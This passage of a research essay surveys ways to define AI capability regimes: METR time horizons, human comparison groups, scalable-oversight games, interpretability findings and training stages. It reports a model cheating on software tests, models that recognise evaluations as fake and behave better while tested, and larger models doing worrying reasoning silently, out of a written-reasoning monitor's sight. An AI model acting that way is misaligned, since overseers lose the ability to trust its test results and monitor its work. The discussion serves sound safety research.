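In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and moved to new testing software. Claude Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise, so a model could cross a dividing line set at three hours without changing.

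The estimates became less certain as fewer tasks remained that models could fail. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR treated cheating that it did not establish where the frontier was.

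On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's account of the results, which puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a human working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. These figures are secondhand, but they fit the earlier trend, in which the doubling time fell from about seven months over 2019–2025 to 89 days for models since 2024.

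A steady doubling doesn't show where a regime ends, and the doublings may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models. METR assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the time a person needs to complete it doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, fitted to all the models together, which predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's approach did.

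Their curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that tasks in that range that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A model's horizon can therefore jump from 4 to 15 minutes with very little improvement. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. A boundary at 10 minutes would have separated models of nearly the same ability.

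On this evidence, the edges of the flat stretch are probably not natural boundaries. The stretch might reflect the tasks that METR happened to collect. Kwa and colleagues saw success rates jump in a similar way at around one minute, where one set of tasks gave way to another. To show otherwise, someone would have to find the same stretch in a new set of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the curve could turn unusually flat or steep again for tasks longer than those in METR's suite, and the newest models are now in that range.

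### Which people, with what tools and how much time?

The choice of people for the comparison can change a model's measured capability more than a generation of progress does. When METR tested models on a few of its own coding jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held more widely, a 10-hour task for a contractor would take a maintainer between about half an hour and two hours. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge, and the models' results on the coding jobs matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. But very long tasks often have no measured human time. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

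Tools raise a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and to give people the same tools. That is fair, but if everyone can search the web, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. They also accept that a model's measured intelligence depends on its harness (the software around it), which is awkward because we wouldn't normally say that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

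The schemes differ on whether speed matters. METR asks people to work as fast as they can but ignores how long the model takes. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of the score, and Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately from the ten faculties. If one model writes a good legal brief in a minute and another takes a day, the two could rank equally under METR's scheme but not under that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

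Writing down the conditions largely solves these problems with human comparison. If two evaluators agree in advance on the people, the tools and the time allowed, they should usually agree on where a model falls. But contractors and maintainers are equally clear reference groups, and nothing about the model makes one of them the correct choice. The choice has to depend on the purpose of the comparison. An employer thinking of replacing freelancers should use freelancers, and a company worried about a model attacking its own code might prefer maintainers.

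### Abilities with a different shape

A more fundamental objection is that human labels imply things that are true of people but not of models. Someone who can solve difficult mathematics problems can almost certainly count. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) describes models that do well on advanced reasoning but remain unreliable at counting and simple symbol manipulation, a pattern it calls ability inversion. If an evaluator calls such a model an "expert", a reader will reasonably assume that it has the basic skills too.

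Task length has the same weakness. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics tasks are quick for people but hard for AI, while other tasks would take people an extremely long time and AI very little. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A five-hour horizon therefore describes a model's performance on METR's kind of task, and applying it to driving or video editing would be a guess.

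Fang and colleagues nevertheless base their classification on human psychology, with 14 areas of ability and 91 subskills. They do not assume that models think or develop like people, but they find the human list useful because it is broad enough to reveal what researchers have neglected. When they sorted 15,934 papers on language models by the abilities studied, six of the 14 areas appeared in fewer than 2 per cent of the papers. A list based on existing benchmarks would probably have missed the same areas.

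This is a good defence of using people to decide what to measure, but it doesn't help much with where to put the dividing lines. Human categories can also leave out abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention that some AI systems perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance using laser light, and expect future systems to develop other abilities outside the paper's ten faculties. If a new regime began with one of those abilities, a scale based on human abilities might not detect it.

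### Comparing a model with its overseer

For safety, the most relevant person may not be an average adult or a skilled professional but whoever has to check the model's work. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep a system under control, and a Houdini, the usually more capable system that tries to get past it. Each has a rating for the game on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

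1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Engels and colleagues distinguish a player's rating in one game from its general ability and relate the two with a line that has a floor and a ceiling. Up to a general ability of g₁, the player is too weak to play the game at all, and its rating stays at the floor. Between g₁ and g₂, the rating rises in a straight line. Above g₂, the player has mastered the game, and its rating stays at the ceiling.

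Suppose that in some game, for both players, the floor is 800, g₁ is 1,000, g₂ is 1,400, and each point of general ability in between adds one point to the game rating. The ceiling is then 1,200. A Guard with a general ability of 1,100 has a game rating of 900, and does as follows against different Houdinis:

| Houdini's general ability | Houdini's game rating | Guard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
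| 900 | 800 | 64% |
| 1,100 | 900 | 50% |
| 1,250 | 1,050 | 30% |
| 1,400 | 1,200 | 15% |
| 1,800 | 1,200 | 15% |

These are regimes in the full sense, because a rule that works in one ("a more capable Houdini is harder to control") fails in the other two. But the formula always produces three regimes, so fitting it to data will give a floor and a ceiling even if a plain slope would fit nearly as well. In their later experiments, Engels and colleagues guard against this with a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters, so they include a ceiling only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

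The clearest evidence for all three regimes comes from a toy game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. Engels and colleagues asked language models to write programs that play it. They measured the models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers. As general ability increased, the programs' results were flat, then rose, then levelled off. They levelled off because a player who always leaves the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 cannot lose, so a more capable model cannot improve on that strategy. The flat stretch at low ability is less certain, since some of the weaker models did not fit the pattern well.

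Perfect play is much harder to define when a model is trying to get a vulnerability past a reviewer, so there may be no ceiling within reach. The point at which oversight becomes unacceptable also need not be at either bend. If a developer chooses to require that the Guard win at least 40 per cent of the time, the limit in the example is a Houdini with a general ability of about 1,170, which is partway up the slope, where nothing else changes.

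The boundary also depends on the overseer's ability. If the Guard in the example had a general ability of 1,400, its chance against the strongest Houdini would rise from 15 to 50 per cent. A regime defined this way therefore describes a model and its overseer together, and it can differ between tasks. In one of Engels and colleagues' games, where a judge listens to two debaters, greater general ability helped the judge but not the debaters. In another, where the Houdini hides a flaw in a program, greater general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard.

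All of these Guards were language models. Evaluators would have to use people as Guards to find where human review stops working, and would again need to specify those people's skill, time and tools.

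## Can a model's internal representations show its regime?

Nearly all the definitions so far sort models by what they do. Engineers can recognise turbulent water in a pipe without measuring the pressure, by injecting a thread of dye that runs straight in smooth flow and breaks up in turbulence. If something inside language models changed as visibly at a certain point, researchers could look for the boundary inside the model and would depend less on the choice of test.

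### The valley of confused abstractions

The clearest proposal of this kind comes from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) describes Olah's graph of how easily people can interpret a model against the model's strength. The curve starts high with simple models such as linear regression, where each input has a single readable coefficient. It then drops into a "valley of confused abstractions", climbs to a second peak around human-level performance, and falls again.

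Olah's theory is that models in the valley lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that don't quite match anything real. For instance, a weak image classifier with no room for the concept "dog" might mix brown textures, green backgrounds and pairs of dark dots, a combination that is harder to interpret than "dog". Stronger models can express the real concept. Beyond human level, Olah expects concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien. If the diagram were used as a definition, it would give four regimes, based on whether a model's concepts are simple, confused, human-like or alien.

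In the comments on Hubinger's post, Olah called the post a pretty accurate description of his views. A reader asked where he would put AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go far better than any person. Olah said he could only speculate, but hoped its abstractions were "in a regime where, with effort, humans can understand them". He pictured the final decline as a stage where abstractions are extremely useful to anyone who masters them but take more and more effort to master. That decline is gradual, so his description doesn't specify where the human-like regime ends.

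Hubinger suspects that the decline exists only because the diagram assumes an unaided human overseer. He thinks interpretability might keep rising or level off with a stronger overseer, such as a person assisted by AI. The last boundary would then depend on the overseer as well as the model, as it did in Engels and colleagues' oversight games.

The evidence for the diagram is thin, as Olah acknowledges. He drew it for a talk in about 2017 and later wrote, in the forum discussion *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, that people shouldn't take it too seriously. His observations, which he described as neither rigorous nor systematic, were all of image models. A network that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and very hard if it has one. Larger digit networks are perhaps slightly easier than that. AlexNet,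 a well-known photo classifier from 2012, is noticeably easier, and its 2014 successor InceptionV1 is easier still.

Another participant linked to *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which used more than 120,000 human responses to compare nine image models. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), and the latest models appeared to be harder. Among image models, the rise in interpretability after the valley may therefore have ended with InceptionV1, the last network on Olah's list.

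Daniel Filan raised a different objection in a review beneath Hubinger's post. Even if a system uses concepts that people would find easy to understand, researchers may not be able to recover them. People easily understand most human concepts, yet neuroscientists can't identify those concepts from the brain's wiring. A low point on the curve could therefore mean either that a model's concepts are confused or that the researchers' tools are poor.

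### What does "model strength" measure?

The horizontal axis of Olah's diagram has no unit. The axis can't be the number of parameters, because InceptionV1 has about a twelfth as many as AlexNet but classifies photos more accurately. Accuracy would put those two in the right order, but digit recognisers, photo classifiers and language models have no common accuracy scale. "Human-level performance" is marked on the axis, but a model that recalls far more facts than any person and counts worse than a child could be placed on either side of that mark.

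The missing unit made it hard for the forum participants to agree about language models. The person who started the discussion had imagined that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was near the bottom of the valley and that much bigger models were further along. For example, GPT-2 might be too small to have a single crisp concept for both "cheese" and the French "fromage", while a larger model would have one.

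Neel Nanda, who now leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubted that the valley exists for language. He pointed out that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, and said this was completely unlike what happens with images. The author replied that this still fitted the diagram if one-layer transformers were on the first peak and current large models had not yet left the valley. Someone else suggested putting an even simpler model on the peak, one that uses only which words a text contains, so that every transformer would be somewhere on the way down.

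Without a unit, no observation can decide between these placements, because the conjecture fits either trend. If models get harder to interpret as they grow, they could be entering the valley, and if they get easier, they could be leaving it. To test the conjecture, someone would have to choose a scale, such as pre-training loss on a fixed text, and predict where on it the curve will turn.

The vertical axis is also ambiguous. One participant suggested that it might show the total amount of a model's ability that people can understand, rather than the proportion. Suppose researchers understand 9 of a tiny model's 10 skills and 90 of a large model's 1,000. The diagram would show a fall from 90 to 9 per cent if the axis measured the proportion, but a tenfold rise if it measured the total.

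Olah also suggested that the valley might appear because weak models have memorised quirks of their training examples, which makes them hard to interpret, or that the pattern might be specific to vision. For language models, he thought the main cause was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activity. If he is right, a better method for separating these patterns would make a model easier to interpret without changing it, so the valley would not be a stable boundary.

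### What circuits and probes can detect

Olah's curve depends on an overall impression of how clear a model is, but interpretability researchers can also study specific circuits. They identify a circuit by tracing which parts of the network feed into which, then altering those parts to see whether the output changes. Nanda describes one such circuit in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of outside reviews of an Anthropic paper. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model combines the two names when it reaches "Jordan" and retrieves many facts about the player, including basketball and Chicago. A later part of the circuit selects basketball because the next word should be a sport.

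A probe is a small program that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. A linear probe uses the formula

P(property is present) = σ(w · h + c),

where h is the list of activations, w gives each activation a weight, c is a constant, and σ again converts any number into a probability. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without the property, then adjust w and c until the formula tells them apart.

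A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. When a model processes "Jordan" before answering "basketball", a probe might detect Chicago, even though Chicago contributes nothing to the answer. A probe can also compute something that the model doesn't. Suppose a model stores 23 in one activation and 34 in another but never adds them. A probe trained to output sums could give both activations a weight of one and return 57, but this wouldn't be evidence that the model has an adding circuit.

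To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations that the probe reads and check whether the model's answer changes to match. A matching change is good evidence that the model uses the information, but it doesn't explain how the model computed it. Nanda makes a similar distinction between methods that find a model's variables and methods that find its algorithms. The internal-computation account of capability requires the algorithm, which is much harder to find.

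### Facts that a model encodes but does not express

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to test whether models encode more facts than they express. For each question, it pairs every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and scores all the answers by some method. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the proportion of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. External scoring methods can use only the model's token probabilities, while internal methods can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a significantly higher average K than every external one.

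One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Google's open model Gemma 2 9B gave a 76 per cent probability to "BMW". With two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, there are eight pairs to rank:

| How the answers are scored | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
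| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability of replying "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Linear probe | 8 of 8 | 1 |

In the full experiment, Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. The probe gave a higher K than any external method for every model on every type of question, by an average of 40 per cent. On 9 per cent of questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

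This is a serious problem for anyone who infers a lack of knowledge from a failed test. Repeated sampling would not have revealed these facts. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe pick from each model's own answers, accuracy rose from 21 to 24 per cent. It reached 32 per cent when they added any correct answers the model had missed.

However, the amount of hidden knowledge doesn't rank models by strength. Gemma and Llama 3 8B, Meta's open model, answered almost the same share of questions correctly when they chose the most likely token at each step (22.7 and 22.1 per cent). But the gap between internal and external knowledge was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Llama, so it measures something that the scores don't. Before treating it as a difference of regime, researchers would have to show that it predicts something else, such as how many more facts each model can express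 after a little fine-tuning.

The gap may also be smaller than it looks. The definition compares the probe with every possible external method, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. One of these, asking the model whether an answer was true, did much better than the other two, and a different question might do better still. They also trained the probe on answers they had already marked right or wrong, so it needed an outside source of correct answers to measure the models' knowledge.

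### Abilities that appear first under intervention

A model can also have a hidden skill. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked them for a small blue circle, which was not in the training data. Early in training, the generators produced something close to one of the combinations they were trained on. Later, their outputs shifted abruptly towards a small blue circle.

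At this turn, Park and colleagues could get the right picture by altering the generator's internal representations, but the ordinary request worked only after more training. Their definition of capability allows for this because it requires only that the model can produce the new combination, however someone gets it to do so. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the definition includes changes to the activations among the background conditions.

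The order in which the generators learned colour and size depended on the training pictures. When Park and colleagues increased the contrast between red and blue, the generators learned colour sooner, and when they increased the difference between large and small circles, the generators learned size sooner. Two generators of equal size could therefore cross the same two boundaries in opposite orders.

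An intervention can also supply the ability it is meant to reveal, just as a prompt can contain the answer to a sum. This is less of a worry for the small blue circle, because the generator had no such picture to retrieve and had to combine the size and colour itself.

Park and colleagues suggest that generative models in general acquire abilities internally before showing them in their behaviour, but their evidence comes from image generators, mostly with simple shapes. If language models do the same, each skill would have an earlier boundary inside the model and a later one in its behaviour. The earlier boundary matters more for a model whose parameters are public.

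### Do representations converge or become more linear?

If concepts become crisper as models grow stronger, different models' concepts might also become more alike. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that large models are converging on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from text and others from images. Researchers can test this by comparing which inputs each model represents as similar. They can't compare activations directly, because the thousandth activation in one model doesn't correspond to the thousandth in another. If two models both represent "violin" as more similar to "cello" than to "tractor", and agree on thousands of such comparisons, their representations are alike.

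This makes convergence measurable, but it is a matter of degree and is measured between two models, so a model could only be in a "converged regime" relative to a chosen reference group. Convergence also wouldn't show whether the shared concepts were human-like. Very strong models could converge closely on concepts that no person has, which is compatible with the far end of Olah's diagram.

Linearity is easier to measure in a single model. A model represents a concept linearly if one direction in its activations corresponds to that concept, so that a linear probe can read it. Nanda expects this for widely used concepts. Many different circuits may need the information that a text is about basketball, and it is efficient for them all to read it from the same direction, much as programmers agree on a shared data format.

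Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, reported that language models represent the truth of simple factual statements linearly once they are large enough. This apparent boundary between small and large models may partly reflect the use of a linear probe. Suppose a small model marks a statement as true by giving two activations the same sign and as false by giving them opposite signs. No linear probe on those activations can separate the true statements from the false ones, but a probe with one more layer could do so easily, and so could a later layer of the model. The small model would then encode truth as well as the large one, but in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

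### A shared workspace

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which starts from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, most of the brain's processing is automatic, but a small part enters a shared workspace where it becomes available for speech and deliberate thought. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader whose brain adjusts posture and breathing automatically, but who can describe and think about a plan to go shopping.

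To look for something similar in language models, Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ stands for the activations at that layer and h_final for the activations at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in the first would alter the second, and they averaged it over 1,000 passages of text. Combining J_ℓ with the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores, gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at layer ℓ. Pushing the activations in that direction makes the model more likely to output the token now or later.

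In Claude Sonnet 4.5, only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time, and they account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in activations. But they strongly influence reasoning that the model doesn't write down. When the model is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

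They also found information that was present but unused in some tasks. When the model read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" made the model name the wrong language, and answer Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage after the same swap, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. A probe for the passage's language would have succeeded in every case, so it would not have shown which tasks used this representation.

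Removing the ten most active directions at each token showed which tasks depend on the workspace. Scores on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification hardly changed. Scores on multi-step factual reasoning fell almost to zero when the removal covered enough layers. On tasks such as translation and sonnet writing, Sonnet 4.5 with these directions removed did much worse than an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Two models with similar exam scores might therefore differ greatly in how well they use their workspaces.

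### Does the workspace separate weak models from strong ones?

The presence of a workspace does not distinguish between the models that researchers have examined. Gurnee and colleagues found the main effects in Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and the workspace was already there after pre-training. Working from a draft of the paper, Nanda and two junior researchers reproduced the core results on Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.6 27B, although some effects were weaker.

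In some of the more demanding tests on Qwen, the lens did not reveal planned rhymes in poetry or the intermediate steps of arithmetic. Nanda attributes this to either mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities. If weaker abilities are the cause, silent planning might mark a boundary between Qwen and the Claude models, but a single failed replication can't establish that.

The strength of the effects might be more informative than their presence. On 50 questions like the one about the spider, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku and 70 per cent in both Sonnet and Opus. If there was one trial per question, that is 27 successes against 35, and chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal. The test also found no difference between Sonnet and Opus.

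A clearer trend appeared when Gurnee and colleagues told the models to think about something, such as citrus fruits, while copying out an unrelated sentence. The target concept tended to show up in the lens more often in larger models. But the comparison covers only a few models from one company, and the increase is gradual, with no obvious place to put a boundary.

The workspace's size is an even less reliable basis for comparison. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory of the brain, point out that many of the 25 active directions are different words for the same idea, and they put the true content at about six ideas. The count also depends on the tokenizer, because the lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean",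 and Nanda's team found these active when the model read ambiguous sentences. If a model without such tokens had the same concept, the lens would miss it. Differences in workspace size between developers' models would therefore partly reflect differences in vocabulary.

Gurnee and colleagues did find one abrupt change within a single model. They fed Sonnet 4.5 an artificial blend of two country names. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they settled close to one country or the other. This change occurs between layers each time the model processes such a blend, so it doesn't distinguish one model from another.

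Dehaene and Naccache use "regime" in a similarly local sense. When a model continues a text with regular line breaks, it tracks the length of each line, but the count appears in the workspace only when someone asks for it. They describe this as information passing "from an automatic to an accessible regime on demand". The same information can therefore be in either regime within the same model, depending on the question.

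### Could an internal boundary predict anything about safety?

No internal measure yet sorts models into regimes without reference to behaviour. Even the Jacobian lens, which needs no marked answers, finds directions by their effect on the model's output. This dependence would be acceptable if the measure revealed something that ordinary tests miss, just as a blood test checked against known cases can detect an illness before symptoms appear.

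There is some evidence that a model's internal representations can show its regime. In tests of whether a model would misbehave, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", suggesting that the model had represented the situation as a test. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these representations, the model could show harmful behaviour that it had not shown before. Krakovna and colleagues gave situational awareness as an example of a skill that might trigger an abrupt change in a system's abilities, so an internal sign of it would help evaluators judge how far to trust good behaviour. Nanda finds the unexpected words fairly persuasive but is less sure about the suppression results, because preventing a model from using a word may change its behaviour in other ways.

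A more promising measure might be the number of reasoning steps a model can complete without writing them down. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. Developers often monitor models by reading their written reasoning, which works best when a model has to write down the difficult steps. Nanda warns that larger models can do more in a single pass through the network and might carry out the most worrying steps there, so he doesn't expect this monitoring to work forever.

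Researchers could test whether this creates a boundary. They would count the silent steps that models from several developers can manage, using interventions to confirm that each model uses the intermediate results. Separately, they would measure how often a monitor of the written reasoning catches planted sabotage. The number of silent steps at which the detection rate began to fall quickly would be a good candidate for a boundary. But the interventions require access to a model's activations, so independent evaluators could run the test only on open models or with the developer's help.

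## Can the stage of training define the regime?

Interpreting a model's activations is difficult, but developers also have a record of its training. Some researchers follow a single training run and look for points where something measurable changes. Others describe a model by the steps of the development pipeline it has gone through, such as "pre-trained" or "trained with reinforcement learning". Either kind of stage could define a regime if the same generalisations held throughout the stage.

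### Induction heads and a bump in the loss

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known boundary within a training run. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without changing its parameters. Transformers do this with attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

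An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and, a page later, another "Mrs". A head in an earlier layer has already labelled each token with the one before it, so the induction head can attend to whatever followed the first "Mrs" and make "Dursley" more likely.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models got better at predicting "Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter",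 because they now predicted "Dursley" again.

A change in the loss is better evidence of a broad change than a jump on one benchmark, since the loss averages over all kinds of text. Olsson and colleagues also moved the boundary by changing the architecture. Ordinary one-layer models cannot form induction heads and never gain much in-context learning. When the architecture was altered so that a single layer could form these heads, one-layer models gained in-context learning and deeper models gained it sooner. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

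The evidence for large models is weaker because Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training and did not try removing the heads. They acknowledge that another change at the same time, such as gaining a general ability to combine layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) notes that relatively little is known about how these heads emerge.

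This boundary also comes too early in training to separate finished models. The largest models in the study crossed it in the first 1 or 2 per cent of training. If it stayed at the same number of tokens, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would cross it after 0.03 per cent of training. Models of very different sizes reached about the same score of 0.4, so they would all belong to the same regime.

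### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, starts to generalise. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied this in a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible questions. The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100 per cent.

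The researchers worked out the algorithm it had learned, which resembles adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the hand has gone past twelve. The network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. Its score for a possible answer c to a + b is roughly

Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), where wₖ = 2πk/113.

Each frequency k sets how far the hand turns when a number goes up by one, and αₖ is the weight of that frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum when c is the right answer, while for any wrong answer the cosines partly cancel out. The finished network used five frequencies.

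Nanda and colleagues then looked back through the training run for signs of this algorithm. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions after removing the five frequencies from the network's output. It rises as the network comes to depend on them. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only those frequencies, and it falls as the algorithm becomes able to produce the right answers on its own.

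| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | Stays high | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Loss on unseen questions | Stays high | Stays flat | Drops suddenly |

The sudden improvement therefore comes after the circuit has formed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up, describes the general algorithm as hampered by noise from the memorised answers. Weight decay, which pushes parameters towards smaller values during training, eventually removes those answers. The network can add before epoch 9,400 if capability is defined by internal computation, but only from around epoch 10,000 if it is defined by test scores, and this difference is not due to measurement error.

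The timing of the stages also depends on the training method. With less weight decay, grokking takes much longer, and without weight decay or a similar constraint, it doesn't happen on this task. With enough training examples, performance on seen and unseen questions improves together, so there is no separate memorising stage.

A similar delay in a dangerous ability could give developers useful warning. But Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which frequencies to look for, and they could not predict when the drop would come. They also caution that their measures are specific to small networks on one task.

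Research on how large models learn facts suggests that a model doesn't go through such stages for all its knowledge at the same time. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes work on continued pre-training in which a model quickly forms a rough circuit for new facts, then settles on a structure and makes it more efficient. It does this more easily for facts related to what it already knows. A model could therefore still be forming circuits for Basque history while refining those for football.

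### The local learning coefficient

Researchers would ideally find stages without having to know the algorithm in advance. The local learning coefficient, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, measures how freely a model's parameters can vary before its predictions get worse. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the current loss, at a point where training has settled. For small ε,

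V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

If a model has one parameter w and a loss of w², w has to stay within 0.01 of zero to keep the loss below 0.0001. To keep the loss below any small ε, w has to stay within √ε, or ε^(1/2), of zero, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, w can go as far as 0.1 from zero, and λ is 1/4. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A low λ therefore indicates a simple solution that leaves much of the network free to vary, and λ usually rises as the network learns more intricate structure.

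Jesse Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, tracked this coefficient while training a small language model with two attention layers. They estimated it by sampling nearby parameters and measuring how much the loss increased, and they placed stage boundaries where the coefficient's curve levelled off. The stages roughly matched what the model was learning: common pairs of tokens, then longer common sequences, then the heads that label each token with the previous one, and finally the induction heads. The coefficient can therefore separate developments that fall within Olsson and colleagues' single window.

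The method needs no benchmark, so the boundary can't be an artifact of a harsh scoring rule. But the estimate depends on how far from the current parameters the method samples, and finding a plateau in a noisy curve requires deciding how much to smooth it. An outside evaluator would also need snapshots of the parameters from throughout training, which few developers release.

### Phases in the geometry of representations

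Melody Li and colleagues (2025) used larger models in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They examined two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. One of their measures was effective rank, roughly the number of directions that a model's activations make use of. If pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i, the effective rank is

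exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

The effective rank is 4 when four directions have 25 per cent each, but about 1.2 when one direction has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each.

During pre-training, the representations first collapsed into few directions, then expanded, and then contracted again along the less important directions. Memorisation of short token sequences peaked during the expansion, and results on downstream tasks improved during the later contraction. The stages came in the same order in both model families, which is the best evidence here that a sequence of stages can carry over from small models to larger ones.

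But an evaluator would need several snapshots to tell a model's stage of training from its effective rank. The measure falls, rises and falls again, so a model can have the same value in all three phases. Melody Li and colleagues found that in post-training, instruction tuning tended to expand the representations again, while reinforcement learning tended to contract them.

### A break in a very small model

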